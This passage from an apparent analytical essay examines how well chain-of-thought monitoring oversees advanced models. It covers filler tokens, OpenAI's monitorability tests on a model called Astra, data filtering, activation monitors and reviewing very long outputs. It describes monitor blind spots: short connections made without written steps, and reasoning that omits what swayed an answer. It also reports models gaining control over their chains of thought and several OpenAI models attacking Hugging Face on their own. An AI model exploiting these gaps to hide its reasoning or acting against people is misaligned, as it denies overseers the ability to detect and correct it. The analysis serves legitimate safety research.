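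Meaningless text also helps. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Opus 4.5 had to answer a set of fairly easy competition problems immediately, and it solved 45% without filler and 51% with filler such as a row of numbers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found gains from filler in many leading models, but no clear benefit for GLM-5. GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 98.5% of the time without filler and 100% with it. In 2023, GPT-4 was correct only 59% of the time with three-digit numbers.

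These results weaken the case for monitoring less than they seem to. Multiplication needs only a shallow circuit. Filler adds positions where a model can compute in parallel, and by the formulas above, a few hundred extra tokens barely change the opaque depth. A task that takes a person half an hour may involve a lot of parallel work and few dependent steps. Models still have to write out long serial calculations in the text, but more tasks turn out not to need such calculations, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which tasks those are. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for testing which dangerous things models can do without a chain of thought, to establish that single forward passes can't cause a catastrophe.

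Researchers disagree about the cause of Astra's jump. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture, while Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Both may be partly right, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improves as a model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. If better prediction is enough to improve unwritten reasoning, a company can't keep it at its current level just by avoiding loops.

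### How readable the written reasoning is

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, a reader may not be able to follow it, or it may leave out steps that led to the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, has a language model score the reasoning on both counts, which it calls legibility and coverage. This takes few resources, but it doesn't test whether a monitor can use the reasoning to catch problems.

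The tests that OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) do check this. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds of question:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something, such as adding a hint to the prompt. Did the change influence the answer?
- **Process.** The problem has only a few possible solutions, for instance because it needs a particular theorem. Which steps did the model take?
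- **Outcome.** The researchers can measure some property of the result, such as cheating on a programming task. Does the result have that property?

The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

The monitor scored lower on Astra than on the older GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it could read only the chain of thought. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra writing less, sometimes almost nothing. The gap largely closed in several tests when both models wrote at length, but it remained in two. When the monitor could read only the actions and final answers, it did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them.

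This pattern fits the distinction between necessity and propensity. Astra is less inclined to write out its reasoning and needs to do so less often, but its long reasoning is still mostly informative. OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning that a task requires. This is good support for the argument of Korbak and colleagues, though it comes from one company's tests of its own model. In March 2026 OpenAI published a reassuring result in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but six months later Astra turned out to have much more control over its chain of thought. AISI has reached a similar view from its own testing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

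Training may be able to reverse some of the loss of monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for writing reasoning that carries information about their own output. The method needs no monitor, so it avoids teaching models to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The causes in those models were known, such as compressed reasoning, so the result may not apply to a model like Astra, where OpenAI is still looking for the cause.

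### Connections that leave no written trace

None of this gives much protection against breadth, because the argument from necessity applies to long chains, and a connection between distant fields can be very short. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease takes two lookups, and Astra can often do four or five without writing out the steps. A model could make such a connection within one forward pass and write only the conclusion. A monitor would then see a suggestion to try fish oil, but not the facts about blood that link it to the disease.

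A model may make some connections during training rather than while answering a question. In the hidden-city experiments of Treutlein and colleagues, the model seems to have worked out during training that City 50337 was Paris. A monitor watching it later answer a question about the city's food would therefore not have seen it make that connection.

Many distant connections probably leave a trace in a model's written reasoning. Models recall obscure facts much better when they can write down related ones first, so writing out its reasoning helps a model find a connection. But this only makes a trace more likely, and newer models recall more without such help. Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced an answer. In one of OpenAI's tests with health questions, the researchers' intervention shifted Astra's answers overall, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent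 of the intervention.

A monitor also needs some breadth of knowledge to understand what it reads. Each half of a dangerous combination may be an ordinary textbook fact, so a monitor can detect the danger only if it can recognize what the two facts imply together. This is a problem for developers who use an older model to monitor a newer one, because the older model may miss the connections that the newer one can make.

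### Limiting breadth in other ways

If people can't count on reading a model's reasoning as it connects facts, they can try to keep the model from learning those facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. The models lacked the filtered knowledge and did no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore it through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could use the information if it appeared in the prompt.

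That exception is serious for models that can search the web. It is also consistent with Greenblatt's tests with lookup tables, where Opus 4.5 combined facts from the prompt far more reliably than facts from memory. Filtering works best for a model that has no search tool, or whose search tool filters results in the same way.

Filtering also works better against dangerous facts than against dangerous combinations of facts. A filter can recognize a document that describes something harmful, but it will pass a paper on blood viscosity. If the harm came from combining that paper with another, the developer would have to remove one of two useful literatures. The hidden-city result also shows that a model can sometimes rebuild a missing fact from indirect hints, though that took thousands of hints about each city, all in the same form, which ordinary text rarely provides.

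Developers can instead test whether a model makes dangerous combinations, but the number of possible combinations makes this difficult. If testers pick 3,000 of the 499,500 pairs of specialties at random and find nothing alarming, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one pair in a thousand is dangerous. Almost 500 pairs could still be dangerous. Specialists can do better by choosing the pairs they fear most, but a model with broader knowledge than theirs may find dangerous pairs they didn't think of. Each test also needs someone who can judge whether the proposed combination would work, and Swanson's combination needed a clinical trial.

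The remaining option is to read the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers can already use them to detect some lookups that the model doesn't write out. But the signal that Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues measured in two-hop prompts was only modestly better than chance, which is far too unreliable for judging a single answer. They also knew which name to look for, and people monitoring a model for unforeseen connections wouldn't.

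Opinions differ on how much improved tools will help. Pachocki hopes to train monitors with direct access to a model's internals and combine them with reading the chain of thought. Redwood Research acknowledges a Google DeepMind paper arguing that researchers can often understand the hidden states of one diffusion model. But Redwood doubts that such methods can fully replace a written chain of thought, and predicts that they will work less well as models grow. A model may make short connections without writing out its reasoning, so even a mediocre activation monitor could help there.

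### Checking work that is too long to read

Deep reasoning leaves a record, but one too long for people to read in practice. Claude's work on the zeros of the zeta function came to 31 million tokens, or roughly 23 million words, which would take one person about nine months to read full-time at 250 words a minute. Other models therefore do the reading. OpenAI runs automated monitors on everything Astra does with tools inside the company, and they alert a person when something looks wrong, so people mostly see what the monitors select.

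Chain-of-thought records are still valuable after an incident, when investigators know which part to read. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

It is often harder to judge whether a long piece of work is correct than to spot a bad intention in it, because spot checks don't work well on chains of dependent steps. Suppose a model delivers 1,000 separate results, and a reviewer checks 50 at random and finds no mistakes. The reviewer can be fairly confident that at least 94% are right. Now suppose the model delivers one argument with 1,000 dependent steps, one of which is wrong. A random check of 50 steps will miss the error 95% of the time, and the conclusion may be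 worthless.

Lean solves this for mathematics by checking every step, but it doesn't make a proof understandable. The Riemann proof, whose first version ran to 17 million lines, passed the checks before anyone had written a full explanation of why it works. This may be acceptable for a theorem, because the statement is short and people can check that it matches what they meant. They can then rely on the result, even without understanding why the proof works or where else its method might apply.

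Most long work can't be checked against a short formal statement. If a model proposes a plan to reorganize a hospital or train a safer successor, nobody can write down in Lean what would make the plan good. Even in fields with exact standards, checking can take longer than the work itself, as it did for Mythos Preview's attack on a shortened version of AES. An organization that receives such results every day has to find many more reviewers, delay using the work, or accept it unread.

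People can make long work easier to check by asking the model to divide its plan into claims that reviewers can test separately, and to stop for approval before any step that nobody can undo. This takes more time and works only where the plan has natural divisions, but it also helps reviewers understand the work, which a certificate from a checker doesn't do.

### Which ability is harder to oversee

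It is probably harder to detect when a model combines distant knowledge than when it reasons in a long chain. Nothing about transformers forces a model to write out a short connection between facts, and filtering, testing and activation monitors each solve only part of this problem. A long chain of reasoning is harder to check for correctness, but people can at least read it if they have the time, or use a monitor they trust.

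How much this difference matters for oversight depends on what happens after the model connects the ideas. If the model has to act on the resulting idea itself, the work will usually take many steps, which are visible in its actions and chain of thought. But in some conversations the idea is all a person needs, as it might be for a well-equipped group that lacks one expert insight. The model can then provide the harmful idea in a single short answer, which a monitor can stop only with enough knowledge to recognize the danger.

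The visibility of deep reasoning also depends on design choices that a company can reverse. Latent reasoning could remove most of this visibility in one generation of models, and better text prediction is already reducing it. Since most known harmful tasks have many dependent steps, losing sight of long reasoning would weaken oversight more than missing short connections does now. OpenAI expects that if future models decline as Astra did, it will soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The company has promised not to accept declines beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the system card doesn't specify the limit.
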